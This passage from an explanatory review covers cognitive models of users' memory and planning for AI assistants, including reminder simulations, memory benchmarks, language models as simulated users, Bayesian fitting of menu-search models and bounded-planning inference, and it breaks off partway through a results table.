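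In the colour-matching tasks, a pair of items earns a bonus only if both agents notice that they match. When the items were in different rooms, the earlier agreement was usually older and harder to reach in memory, so a reminder helped more. It helped even agents with a large radius, because they could see several possible matches and the reminder showed which one their partner meant.

More memory could also cause mistakes. The model never deletes anything, so an agent that searches widely may find several old copies of "we have a green rug" and believe them instead of the newer fact that the rug is already in the study. Walker compares this to believing there are eggs in the fridge after using them for a quiche the night before. A reminder that the rug was gone corrected the error.

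When the penalty for each message was high, reminders could lower the performance of agents with large and small radii alike. They probably also hurt agents with a small radius by pushing out other options. Walker and Rambow had already given this explanation in 1994, when they found that restating values hurt agents with radii of 3 to 5 even though retrieval carried no penalty. But they also deducted one point per message, and restating the value doubles the messages in a proposal. When Walker removed the message penalty as well, the harm was no longer significant. The result for used-up items is better evidence for this explanation, because agents with a small radius did worse even though the extra messages carried no penalty.

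The simulations suggest that a speaker should repeat a fact when $qv > c$, where $q$ is the probability that the fact is out of the listener's reach, $v$ is the average loss if the listener decides without it, and $c$ is the loss from repeating it, including the loss of whatever it pushes out. Suppose $v$ is 10 and $c$ is 5. For a fact from 20 steps ago, the expected benefit $qv$ is about 8.9 for a listener with a radius of 3, so the speaker should repeat it. For a listener with a radius of 7, the benefit is about 3.4, so the speaker should leave it out.

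Walker's agents didn't estimate $q$, and each followed the same strategy throughout a dialogue, whatever its partner could recall. Jordan and Walker (1996), in *Deciding to Remind During Collaborative Problem Solving*, tested agents that decided when to give a reminder, and found that an agent could use its own state of attention as a model of its partner's. This shortcut makes sense for two agents with similar memories who have heard the same conversation. It would work badly for a chat assistant, which can often reread the whole conversation. If the assistant judged the user's memory by its own, it would conclude that the user never needed a reminder.

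No people took part in these simulations. Landauer's model, with a radius of 7, had reproduced human results in a test of whether people remembered that a word was on a list. Walker had no such data for the furniture task and assumed that people would fall somewhere in the middle of the range.

### Ten hours with a chat assistant

*Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the work of 34 finance professionals on a much longer task. They had up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre manufacturer in merger talks. They earned $75 an hour and could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much as they liked. Their prompts averaged 34 words and the replies averaged 404, about twelve times as long. Valuation experts then graded the reports on 101 subtasks.

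The study separates two kinds of cognitive load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, and the researchers estimated it from ratings of how complex each subtask was. Extraneous load comes from how information is presented. They estimated it from how poorly ChatGPT's replies matched the subtasks the user was working on, using a map of the valuation task and a network of related financial concepts. If a user asks about cash-flow forecasts and the reply turns to choosing comparable companies, the estimate goes up.

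| Change of one standard deviation in | Difference in grade, on a scale from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Extraneous load | −0.47 |
| Intrinsic load | −0.15 |
| Use of ChatGPT's material in the report | +0.35 |

Extraneous load was about three times as strongly linked to poor grades as intrinsic load. The link was also stronger for less experienced people. Among those with less than the median experience, each additional standard deviation of extraneous load went with a grade 0.61 points lower. Among the rest, the difference was 0.22 points, which was not significant.

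ChatGPT seemed to do the most harm when it changed the subject. Grades were lower when it introduced subtasks the user hadn't asked about. Replies that ranged over more distant concepts were also associated with lower grades, but this link disappeared once the analysis controlled for changes of subtask. If the pattern is causal, keeping replies on the user's current subtask would help more than shortening them.

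The link between muddled replies and poorer reports may not be causal, because the study did not assign people to receive focused or muddled replies. Someone who doesn't understand valuation may write muddled prompts, get muddled replies and produce a poor report, even if the replies did no harm. Some of the study's other results fit this explanation. Muddled prompts tended to lead to more muddled replies, but the study found no reliable effect of muddled replies on later prompts. The best predictor of a muddled prompt was the same user's previous prompt. People who asked about closely related subtasks together also got better grades.

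The load estimate also doesn't reflect what the user remembers. Two people who had the same conversation would get the same score, even if one had forgotten half of it. Lepine and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a proxy, and they adjust for experience only in the later analysis. The measure could penalise good reminders. If a user has forgotten to justify the discount rate, a reminder introduces a subtask they didn't ask about. By the rule from the furniture task, the reminder may be worth the interruption, but the measure would probably count it as extraneous load.

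Lepine and colleagues calculated load after the work was finished, so ChatGPT could not adapt to it. They also hand-labelled more than 8,500 passages by subtask, which no assistant could do during a conversation. They recommend that assistants respond to signs of high load by simplifying and dealing with one or two issues at a time. To test this advice, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that follows it or one that doesn't. The experiment should include a third assistant that always keeps its replies short and focused, to show whether estimating load adds any benefit.

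### A memory of the user and a model of the user's memory

Many assistants now store facts about their users between conversations. These stored facts are different from a model of what the user remembers. In the phone example, the assistant has a record that the phone was in the kitchen at six o'clock, and the model estimates how likely the user is to remember that now. An assistant needs the record to decide what to say and the estimate to decide whether the user needs to hear it.

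Two benchmarks from October 2026 show how much current research focuses on the record. *MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoProBench, which combines video clips from a wearable camera with an invented year of the wearer's history. The history averages 618,000 tokens (roughly, words and parts of words), and only about 0.2 per cent of it is relevant to a given clip. In one example, the wearer passes sparkling water in a shop, having finished the last bottle at home the day before. The assistant succeeds only if it gives exactly one reminder during the clip, at the right time and with the right content.

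To find out what makes this difficult, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.3-Chat different kinds of help on 150 clips. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| | Memories supplied only at the right time | Memories supplied throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant memories | 96% | 38% |
| Memories found by a standard search | 15% | 8% |

The model could write a good reminder, but it had trouble finding the right memory and choosing the right moment. The researchers' system, MemoProAgent, links the wearer's past events and preferences in a graph and searches it for whatever the wearer is seeing. A separate step then discards memories that are relevant but not worth an interruption. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the system succeeded on 37.5 per cent of clips, compared with 7 per cent for a standard search. Training the model further raised this to 42.4 per cent.

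However, the benchmark treats a reminder as worthwhile whether or not the wearer has forgotten anything. In another example, the wearer took caffeine pills a week ago, felt wired for hours and slept badly. When the wearer comes across such pills again, the correct response is to remind them of this, though most people would probably remember it without help. The benchmark includes 150 clips in which the assistant should stay silent, but Zeng and colleagues made these by deleting the relevant event from the history. The clips therefore test whether an assistant stays silent when it has nothing useful to say, but not whether it does so when the wearer already remembers.

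Zeng and colleagues count a second reminder as a failure because it interrupts the wearer again unnecessarily. This rule is reasonable if the first reminder worked, but a forgetful person who gets distracted may need another. In Walker's simulations, the value of repeating something depended on the listener's memory and on how serious a mistake would be, but the benchmark's score includes neither factor.

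*ProactEgoMem* (Liao, Kokowski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can build the record in the first place. As it watches video of daily life or laboratory work, the assistant must decide for itself when to save the text on a label, keep track of a running tap or note where someone put a hammer. The benchmark has 400 clips and 1,500 multiple-choice questions, such as where the person wearing the camera last put the black pliers. The 13 models tested often started tracking too late, gave false alarms or failed to keep tracking. When the models had to track something from start to finish, the best one scored 17 per cent for matching the correct period.

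Better records would help a great deal. Given the right stretches of video, models answered up to 95 per cent of the questions about labels and other text. When they relied on their own records, they nearly always scored at least 20 points lower. But the scores don't show which answers the wearer had forgotten, because only the assistant was asked. The daily-life clips come from an existing collection, and it is too late to ask the people who recorded them. With new recordings, researchers could ask the wearers the same questions an hour or a day later, then give an assistant the most credit for correctly answering the questions that the wearers got wrong.

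MemoProBench could take a similar step without new video. Its examples already give the age of each event, so it could include an estimate of how likely a person is to have forgotten it. Even a crude forgetting curve would distinguish an empty bottle from yesterday from a preference the wearer mentioned ten months ago. The benchmark could also add clips in which the wearer has just mentioned the fact, and reward the assistant for staying silent in those.

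### Can a language model stand in for a forgetful person?

Collecting data on what real people forget is slow, so a developer might ask a language model to play the user instead. The developer could test a new assistant on the model, or the assistant could consult the model during a conversation to guess what the user remembers. Both uses depend on the model reproducing people's limits as well as their way of talking.

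Early results were discouraging. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ryan Liu and colleagues, who asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to predict people's choices between gambles. The models predicted more rational choices than people make, and their predictions were closer to expected-value theory than to real choices. For example, the theory favours a 50 per cent chance of £100 over a certain £40, but many people would take the £40. An assistant that makes the same mistake about memory will attribute every lapse to a sensible reason. If a user asks the same question twice, it may respond as if the first answer was too brief, when the user has forgotten it.

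One remedy is to train the model on human choices. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. Critics replied that accurate predictions don't make Centaur a model of the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven.

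This criticism matters less when an assistant only has to guess which option a user will pick. Centaur could still help there, because it can predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones and may not need a human memory span to do so. But if the assistant has to decide whether the user still remembers an instruction from 20 minutes ago, a model that forgets nothing will give the wrong answer when the user has forgotten it and needs help.

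Cherep and colleagues tested how eight language models, all now superseded, respond to nudges, using a text version of the prize-basket game from the research on optimal nudging. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose a basket without revealing any information, while GPT-4o Mini often paid to reveal far too much, apparently by uncovering whole rows or columns. Other models came closer to human behaviour, particularly after seeing examples of real people's games. But even with these examples or instructions to reason step by step, the models remained much more sensitive to nudges than people are.

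The effect of a default basket shows why this matters to a designer. The table gives the average points earned.

| | Without a default | With a default | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 | 36.6 |

A designer who used GPT-4o Mini as a test user would overestimate the benefit of the default by a factor of about 2.6. GPT-4o gives nearly the right figure, but perhaps for the wrong reason. With a default, it earned the same average as GPT-4o Mini, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku, to two decimal places. The simplest explanation is that all four accepted the default every time. People sometimes refuse a default, and a designer needs to know when, especially if the default is a poor choice for someone with unusual preferences. Newer models will probably play the game better, but they won't necessarily imitate people's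 mistakes more accurately.

The results on gambles and nudges are compatible because Liu and colleagues asked models to predict what people would do, whereas Cherep and colleagues observed what the models did themselves. A model can predict that people will act more rationally than they do and still accept every default itself. A developer should therefore test a simulated user on the behaviour that matters for the system, such as forgetting in the case of a reminder system.

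A separate memory process, such as Walker's moving pointer or the one in the simulated maze, could instead remove facts from the conversation before the language model reads it. The model would then reply as someone who knows only what is left. The developer could set the forgetting rate or search radius directly, to test an assistant on simulated users with good and bad memories. The developer would still need to check the process against people, for example by pausing real conversations and asking the participants what they remember. The process would also have to produce some false memories, which the maze model left out.

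## Fitting a cognitive model to individual people: menu search

A memory process that stands in for a user has parameters, such as a forgetting rate. To make it resemble one person, a developer has to estimate those parameters from that person's behaviour. The wire-cutting agent's parameters were instead fitted to the pooled responses of 80 people. Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues tried fitting a model to people searching computer menus in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016), which they presented in 2017 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. They wanted to infer how people look and remember using only their click times.

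### What the model simulates

Chen and colleagues' 2015 model applies computational rationality to searching a menu of eight items, arranged in two groups of four related items. The simulated user has a target in mind. At each step it can look at any item, select the item it is looking at, or declare that the target isn't there. A look reveals how closely an item's meaning is related to the target. Eye movements and looks take time. Ending the search correctly earns a large reward, and ending it incorrectly brings a large penalty.

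Nobody programs the order of the search. The simulated user works it out by reinforcement learning over 20 million practice searches, and afterwards always takes the action with the highest value. The model has no softmax noise, so if a real person searches erratically, the fit may blame one of their limits instead. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues estimated up to four quantities:

| Parameter | Meaning |
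|---|---|
| Fixation duration | How long each look takes |
| Selection delay | Extra time to confirm and click the target |
| Menu recall | Probability that the first look brings the whole menu back to mind |
| Peripheral vision | Probability of also taking in the item above or below the one being looked at |

For example, if each fixation lasts 280 ms and the selection delay is 290 ms, someone who finds the target on the second fixation needs 850 ms plus the time for eye movements.

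The assistant in the maze saw every move, so the particle filter that Zhu and colleagues used could look up each move's probability. A click time reveals much less, because a click at 900 ms might follow two slow looks or three quick ones, at any of the items. Even if the user never looks at the same item twice, there are 109,600 sequences of between one and eight looks. To calculate the probability of that click, a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of all the sequences that could lead to it, for every arrangement of meanings in the menu. The simulated user's strategy also changes with the parameters, and no formula gives the new strategy, so the researcher has to train the simulated user again, which took about six hours.

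### Estimating without a formula

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) replaces the missing probability with a comparison between simulated and real behaviour. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Draw a set of parameter values from the prior.
2. Simulate searches with those values.
3. Reduce the simulated and the real searches to the same summary, such as the mean time, and measure the difference.
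4. Keep the values if the difference is within a chosen tolerance, and repeat.

The accepted values approximate the posterior. Suppose a person's searches take 900 ms on average, and simulations with recall probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give means of 1,100, 920 and 700 ms. A tolerance of 50 ms accepts only 0.5. A tolerance of 250 ms accepts all three, so the data rule nothing out, and a tolerance of 10 ms accepts none. *A seven‐step guide to spatial, agent‐based modelling of tumour evolution* describes much the same method for cancer researchers, and advises them to tune the tolerance so that it accepts neither too many candidates nor too few.

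*Using approximate Bayesian computation for estimating parameters in the cue-based retrieval model* (Vasishth, 2020) applies ABC to a model of how readers retrieve words from memory. The usual alternative, grid search, tries evenly spaced parameter values and reports the best one without measuring its uncertainty.

At six hours per simulation, 10,000 random draws would take one processor nearly seven years. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues therefore used a version of ABC called BOLFI, which fits a statistical curve, a Gaussian process, to the differences found so far. This surrogate predicts the difference at every untried value, with a standard deviation for each prediction. BOLFI usually runs the next simulation where the prediction minus one standard deviation is lowest. Suppose the surrogate predicts a difference of 20 ± 10 ms at a recall probability of 0.5, and 50 ± 60 ms at 0.6. The lower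 bounds are 10 and −10 ms, so the next simulation uses 0.6, where the predicted difference is larger but the actual difference could be smaller.

The surrogate also supplies the posterior. Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation*, give the approximation

$$P(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\theta)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon - \mu(\theta)}{\sigma(\theta)}\right)$$

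where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the surrogate's prediction and standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a tolerance of 50 ms, the last factor is 0.999 at a recall probability of 0.5 and 0.5 at 0.6. If the prior is flat, 0.6 is therefore about half as probable as 0.5. Part of that uncertainty comes from having run so few simulations, so the width of the posterior reflects the computing budget as well as what the clicks leave open about the person.

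### Two users with the same average

ABC can use only the information in the summary. Suppose the target is missing from one menu in ten. One user takes 950 ms to find the target when it is there, but only 450 ms to notice when it is missing, because they know the menu. Another takes 750 ms to find the target, but 2,250 ms to check the whole menu when it is missing. Both average 900 ms, so an ABC fit to that average would give them the same recall probability, however many searches were recorded.

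Something similar happened in the first of the three studies that Kangasrääsiö and colleagues ran. They used data that Bailly and colleagues had collected from 21 people, in which the target was missing 10 per cent of the time. With the fixation duration of 400 ms that Chen and colleagues had taken from earlier research, the model predicted an average of 1.49 seconds per search, but people took 0.92. ABC lowered the fixation duration to 244 ms, and the prediction fell to 0.93 seconds. When the target was missing, though, the model still took several times as long as people did.

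In the second study, they compared the two kinds of search separately and added one feature to the model at a time.

| | Time, target missing | Time, target present | Looks, missing | Looks, present | Estimated fixation duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 490 ms | 970 ms | 1.9 | 2.2 | |
| Original model | 1,500 ms | 770 ms | 6.0 | 3.1 | 210 ms |
| With selection delay | 1,300 ms | 1,000 ms | About 6 | About 3 | 170 ms |
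| With menu recall too | 570 ms | 980 ms | 1.8 | 2.1 | 290 ms |
| With peripheral vision too | 640 ms | 1,000 ms | 2.0 | 2.2 | 280 ms |

Menu recall made the biggest difference. The participants saw the same menus repeatedly, and some needed only one look to tell that the target was missing. The researchers fitted the model only to the times, so the numbers of looks recorded by an eye tracker are a better test of it, though not a fully independent one, because the researchers decided what to add after seeing that the original model looked too often.

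Recall also makes the model's search times vary too much when the target is missing. With an estimated recall probability of 87 per cent, the simulated user usually gives up after one look of 290 ms. To reach an average of 570 ms, the other 13 per cent of searches must take about 2.4 seconds each. The model's search times therefore had a standard deviation of 660 ms, compared with 300 ms for people. Real users may remember part of a menu, which the model doesn't allow.

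Adding peripheral vision brought the spread closer to people's but made the average time for missing targets less accurate. The fit was worse by the paper's own measure, which gives most weight to errors in the average. The larger model includes the smaller one as the case where peripheral vision never works, so a thorough search would have found a fit at least as good. Either the search stopped too early or the training was too noisy. Training did vary between runs. Chen and colleagues had reported that simulated users jumped to the fifth item, the first of the second group, but none of the three repeat runs shown in the 2016 paper clearly reproduced this. Several strategies are probably almost equally good, and the simulated user settles on different ones in different runs.

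### One model per person

For the third study, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues chose five people whose times ranged from close to the group average to very far from it. They kept the fixation duration and selection delay at the group's values and fitted the recall and peripheral vision parameters to each person. The recall estimates ranged from 54 to 76 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the whole group, and the peripheral vision estimates ranged from 87 to 96 per cent, compared with 93 per cent.

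Overall, the individual models predicted better than the population model. For most of the five people, the individual model had a smaller error on at least three of four measures, which were the time taken and the number of looks, each with the target present and with it missing. The population model did worst for people far from the average, and an assistant designed around the average user would also work worst for them. The person furthest from the average was hard to predict even with their own model. This person took 3.1 looks when the target was missing and 2.7 when it was present, and may have been checking unusually carefully before giving up.

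The comparison favours the individual models, though. Each was fitted to all of a person's searches and then tested on the same searches, so its predicted times should be closer to that person's even if the differences between people were mostly chance. Only the number of looks was not used in the fitting. It would have been fairer to fit each model to half of a person's searches and test it on the other half.

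The 2016 paper gives the best-fitting values but not the widths of the posteriors, so it is hard to know whether the five people really differed. People needed at least 15 searches with a missing target to qualify. By a rough calculation, the standard error of a recall estimate from 15 such searches would be about 12 percentage points, even if the researchers could have seen which menus the person recalled. Searches with the target present add information, but it is unclear how much. The person whose times were closest to the group's average still got a recall estimate 7 points above the group's, while the estimate for someone with much less typical times differed from the group's by 8 points.

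### Different answers from the same clicks

Kangasrääsiö and colleagues returned to the model in 2019 and compared four ways of fitting it to the same ten people. They simplified the model slightly and gave each method around 700 hours of processor time.

| Method | Fixation duration | Selection delay | Menu recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 260 ms | 150 ms | 61% |
| Nelder–Mead, which improves one guess step by step | 220 ms | 290 ms | 51% |
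| Bayesian optimisation, with a surrogate but no prior | 150 ms | 430 ms | 22% |
| ABC, with a surrogate and a prior | 220 ms | 290 ms | 58% |

Recall estimates differed more between the methods than they had between the five individuals. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues attribute this partly to the methods not having finished converging. But click times also make it hard to tell someone who looks quickly and clicks slowly from someone who does the reverse. For example, leaving out eye movements, a search with two looks and a selection takes 2 × 150 + 430 = 730 ms with the values from Bayesian optimisation, and 2 × 220 + 290 = 730 ms with those from ABC.

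The prior determines the estimate here by favouring fixations of 200 to 400 ms, in line with earlier eye-movement research. That range is reasonable for people in general, but an unusual person's true value may lie outside it, and the clicks would do little to correct the estimate. An eye tracker would measure the fixation duration directly.

The 2019 paper also plots the posteriors of seven individuals but doesn't give their widths as numbers. Three looked much like the group's posterior. One person seemed to have very short fixations and a very long selection delay, which could be real or an extreme case of the same ambiguity. Another person's posterior had a long tail, so its most probable value was some way from its average. An assistant that stored only a single best value for each person would lose this information about uncertainty.

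### From hours to milliseconds

Each fit in the third study took 22 hours on 60 processors, which is far too slow for an assistant to run while its user looks for a menu item. In *Differentiable user models*, Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2023, first posted in 2022) avoid this delay by training a neural network beforehand to imitate the cognitive model. During the interaction, the assistant uses only the network. The network is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in the input would change the output, and use this to improve its estimates quickly.

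The method cut computing time by a factor of more than 100 million, enough to reduce ten hours to less than half a millisecond. It modelled users about as well as existing likelihood-free methods such as ABC. The researchers also showed an assistant using it in a menu-search task that had previously needed hours of computation during the interaction. However, the network imitates the cognitive model and can't correct its errors, so if the model is wrong about how people search, the assistant will still reach the wrong conclusion.

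Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023), in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, trained networks to infer a distribution over a user's parameters directly from their behaviour in typing, menu selection and pointing. Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2023), in *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing*, also trained a system to choose the pointing tasks that would reveal most about a user. A similar system for menus might show people more menus that lack the target, because those searches are the most informative about recall.

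A neural network's quick estimate of a posterior can be overconfident. In an example from the practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), single networks gave posteriors that were too narrow, while an ensemble of five was much better calibrated. Each network also works for only one version of a model, and *CogFormer* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing the parameters or the prior normally means training the network again. The second menu study would have needed a new network for every row of the table.

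The latest research removes much of that work for one class of models. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, November 2026) describes a network that can fit 14.6 billion versions of three models of quick decisions. One of them, the diffusion decision model, treats a decision as noisy evidence building up to a threshold. Training took about a day on one graphics processor and used 192 million simulated datasets, so most of the versions the network can fit were not in its training data. On the diffusion model, its error was 0.054 (zero would be perfect), compared with 0.046 for networks trained on a single version each.

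Adding a fourth model took 6.6 per cent as many simulations as the original training, but gave a higher error (0.134, compared with 0.076 for specialised networks). The models don't include menu search, and Huang and colleagues leave models based on reinforcement learning to future work. They also assume that a person's parameters stay the same throughout a session, so their network can't yet follow someone who is learning a menu or getting tired.

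### Checking a fit

A parameter recovery test checks whether a fitting method can recover the known parameter values of simulated people. For the menu model, a researcher could simulate one user with 150 ms fixations and a 430 ms selection delay and another with 220 ms fixations and a 290 ms delay, then fit the model to each user's clicks. If the estimates for both users came out the same, researchers should not trust the method to tell two real users apart on those parameters. As with the simulated users in the maze, a good result would show only that the method works when its model of people is correct.

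A fitting method may recover a parameter poorly because the behaviour doesn't contain the information or because the method discards it. Huang and colleagues reused part of their network for a model of how attention affects choice, and it could not reliably recover the parameter for how much people discount an option they aren't looking at. A network trained specifically for that model could not recover it either, which suggests that the behaviour doesn't contain the information. They needed this comparison to tell the two causes apart, and they say that finding a general way to do so remains an open problem.

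Predictive checks test the model against real people by simulating behaviour from the fitted values and comparing it with what people did. This is how researchers found the problem with missing targets. In three experiments on real decisions, the network's fits were on average only 15 ms off people's response times in a Stroop task, but 110 ms off when people judged whether statements were true. So even a method that does well on simulated people can still visibly misfit real ones. Predictive checks also cannot distinguish between two sets of values that predict the same clicks, even if only one describes the person.

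Partial pooling helps when there is too little data on each person. It pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average, and pulls harder when the person's own data are less reliable. If the group's average is $m$ with a standard deviation of $s$ between people, and one person's data suggest a value $x$ with a standard error of $e$, the combined estimate is

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(x - m)$$

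Suppose recall averages 69 per cent across the group, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and an estimate from one person's clicks is 54 per cent, with a standard error of 10. The combined estimate is 63 per cent. If more searches reduced the standard error to 3, it would be 56. The third menu study did something similar by hand. It centred its prior for each person's recall on the group's 69 per cent but used a standard deviation of 20 points, which would give 57 per cent in this example with the standard error of 10. A full method also estimates the group's spread from the data. *A Scalable Exponential Random Graph Model* (2025) combines this approach with neural networks in neuroscience, using the group's parameters to help estimate each individual's.

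Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide the people who most need a separate model. If someone searches in a way the model doesn't include, pooling moves their estimates closer to the group's but doesn't make the model fit them any better. Comparing the model's predictions with that person's own searches could reveal the problem.

### How far a number travels

Even a well-estimated value may describe how someone behaves in only one task. Menu recall, for example, depends on how often the person has used that menu. The participants practised with the same menus throughout the experiment, so a single recall probability combines early searches with later ones and is a poor guide to how quickly they would learn a new menu.

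*The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) tested whether parameters that look more general carry over from one task to another. The researchers gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session and analysed the 247 who met the criteria for all three. Participants learned which flower each of four butterflies preferred, which of two boxes held a coin when the correct box sometimes changed, and which key went with each of up to five pictures. The researchers fitted a separate model to each task. The table gives the average values of three parameters.

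| | Butterflies | Coin in a box | Pictures and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | Fixed at 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Forgetting | 0.056 | Not in the model | 0.19 |

A learning rate is the fraction of the gap between expectation and result that a person closes after one trial. Someone who rates an option at 0.5 and then gets a reward worth 1 would raise the rating to 0.89 with a learning rate of 0.77, but only to 0.54 with a learning rate of 0.07. Learning rates varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task.

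An assistant could cope with different averages between tasks if people kept their rank, so that someone who forgot quickly in one task also forgot quickly in another. But after adjusting for age, a person's forgetting in the butterfly task did not significantly predict their forgetting in the picture task (p = 0.13). Both parameters are called forgetting, but one describes the fading of learned values and the other the loss of items from working memory. The noise in people's choices was more consistent across tasks. It was related between the butterfly task and each of the others, but not between the coin and picture tasks, which had the least in common.

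Noisy estimates could have produced the same pattern, so Eckstein and colleagues ran a version of the recovery test. They simulated people who kept the same parameters in all three tasks, analysed the simulated data in the same way, and found that the parameters carried over. For most parameters and pairs of tasks, real people's values carried over significantly less, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models may still have left out something that people do, and using a different model for each task may have made the parameters look less consistent than they are.

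People may also have adjusted to each task. When the coin can move at any time, learning fast and forgetting old results works better. Under computational rationality, strategies should change in this way while the underlying bounds stay the same. The models that Eckstein and colleagues fitted can't distinguish a change in strategy from a change in the bounds, because they estimate the learning rate directly instead of deriving it from a limit and a goal. Their results are therefore a reason to be cautious about the menu model, but they don't refute it. The useful test would be to predict the same people's searches on a menu with a different layout.

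A person's parameters can also stay the same over time without carrying over from one task to another. Eckstein and colleagues cite several recent studies in which the parameters of common learning models had good test–retest reliability, meaning that people got similar values when they repeated the same task. The weekly tests of memory span described earlier also gave consistent results. Reliability limits how strongly two tasks can agree. If each measure has a reliability of 0.7, two measures of exactly the same trait will correlate at only about 0.7. But high reliability doesn't ensure that they agree at all, since a person can have one stable learning rate for moving coins and a different one for pictures.

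When its user opens a new program, an assistant could decide separately how much of each estimate to keep. A fixation duration measured with an eye tracker is probably a good starting point, with some room for change. The recall probability should start low for an unfamiliar menu and rise as the person uses it, at a rate the assistant would have to learn.

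## Telling a limit from noise or a different goal: navigation, language and chess

A fitted limit, such as one on menu recall, helps an assistant only if that limit causes the user's mistakes. Suppose a receptionist tells a hospital visitor that the eye clinic is in the north wing and points to the map on the wall. At the first junction, the visitor turns right into a corridor that heads north and passes the café. The map shows that this corridor ends at a locked door and that the way to the clinic is round to the left. The visitor may have forgotten which wing to go to, or may have turned the wrong way by accident. They may have planned too little, choosing the corridor because it heads north without tracing it as far as the door. They may instead be going to the café for a coffee.

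| | After a reminder of the wing | With more time at the map | On later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot | Usually goes left | Still unsure where to go | Goes wrong mainly after a delay or a distraction |
| Slipped | Usually goes left, with or without the reminder | Usually goes left, with or without the extra time | Goes wrong now and then, at easy junctions as well as hard ones |
| Planned too little | Still turns right | Usually goes left | Makes the same mistake until the route is familiar |
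| Wanted coffee | Still turns right | Still turns right | Turns right whenever coffee appeals, and goes elsewhere if the café moves |

Reminding a visitor and seeing whether they go left next time can easily mislead the assistant. A visitor who slipped will probably go left even without a reminder, so the reminder will seem to have worked. To tell a slip from forgetting, the assistant would have to leave out the reminder on some visits.

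Combining tests works better. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant starts by thinking all four explanations equally likely. After a reminder, visitors who forgot or slipped turn right again 10 per cent of the time, those who planned too little 80 per cent, and those who want coffee 95 per cent. If this visitor turns right again, the probability that they planned too little rises to 0.41 and the probability that they want coffee rises to 0.49. The assistant then offers more time at the map, which would cut the 80 per cent figure to 20 per cent and leave the others unchanged. If the visitor still turns right, the probability that they want coffee rises to 0.83 and the probability that they planned too little falls to 0.15. But the assistant needs a source for these percentages, which already amount to a theory of how each kind of visitor behaves.

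### Planning that stops early

Softmax choice can't represent shallow planning, because it makes the chance of an action depend on how good the action is, not on how hard that is to work out. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate this with an agent in a maze with coloured stars. The agent goes to a blue star when it is the only one, but prefers an orange star when both are there. When the route to the orange star is harder to find, though no longer, the agent goes to the blue star again. No fixed set of values for the stars would make a perfect planner behave like this, and softmax choice gives the same odds in both two-star mazes.

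Jacob and colleagues replace the noise with a planning procedure that stops early. They use anytime algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and have one ready whenever they stop. In a maze, for example, a planner can consider every square one move away, then every square two moves away, and so on, and head for the best square found so far. The number of steps before it stops is the planning budget, $\beta$. Each person or group $i$ has a distribution over budgets, described by parameters $\eta_i$, and draws a new budget for every action. The probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is then

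$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \sum_{\beta} p(\beta \mid \eta_i)\; \pi(a \mid s;\, R_\theta,\, \beta)$$

where $R_\theta$ is the reward, which describes the goal. The fit looks for the values of $\theta$ and $\eta_i$ that together make the observed actions most probable. The sum over budgets costs little, because a long search passes through all the shorter ones on the way. Getting the answers for every budget from 1 to 20 takes 20 steps, compared with 210 if each search started afresh.

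An example with the two stars shows why the goal and the planning budget have to be inferred together. Suppose an observer thinks the agent is equally likely to prefer either star. The agent is also equally likely to have a short budget, with which it finds the orange star only in the easy maze, or a long one, with which it finds that star in both mazes. It follows its plan 90 per cent of the time. If it goes to the blue star in the hard maze, the probability that it prefers blue rises from 0.5 to 0.64. If it then goes to the orange star in the easy maze, that probability falls to 0.17, and the probability that it prefers orange and has a short budget reaches 0.75. An assistant that used both choices could give the agent a hint at the start of the hard maze, whereas one that inferred the goal from the first choice alone would probably have helped it reach the wrong star.

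### Mazes, colour names and chess moves

Jacob and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. The model predicted the next move in the mazes and the chess games, and which colour a speaker meant in the colour game. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Task, and how the fit grouped the players | Same planning for everyone | Fitted noise or search setting | Fitted budget |
|---|---|---|---|
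| Maze, by simulated agent | 16 | 20 | 44 |
| Colour game, by players' success | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Colour game, by difficulty | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess, by player's rating | 43.64 | 43.77 | 44.17 |
| Chess, by opponent's rating | 43.64 | 43.84 | 44.17 |
| Chess, by time limit | 43.64 | 43.61 | 44.15 |

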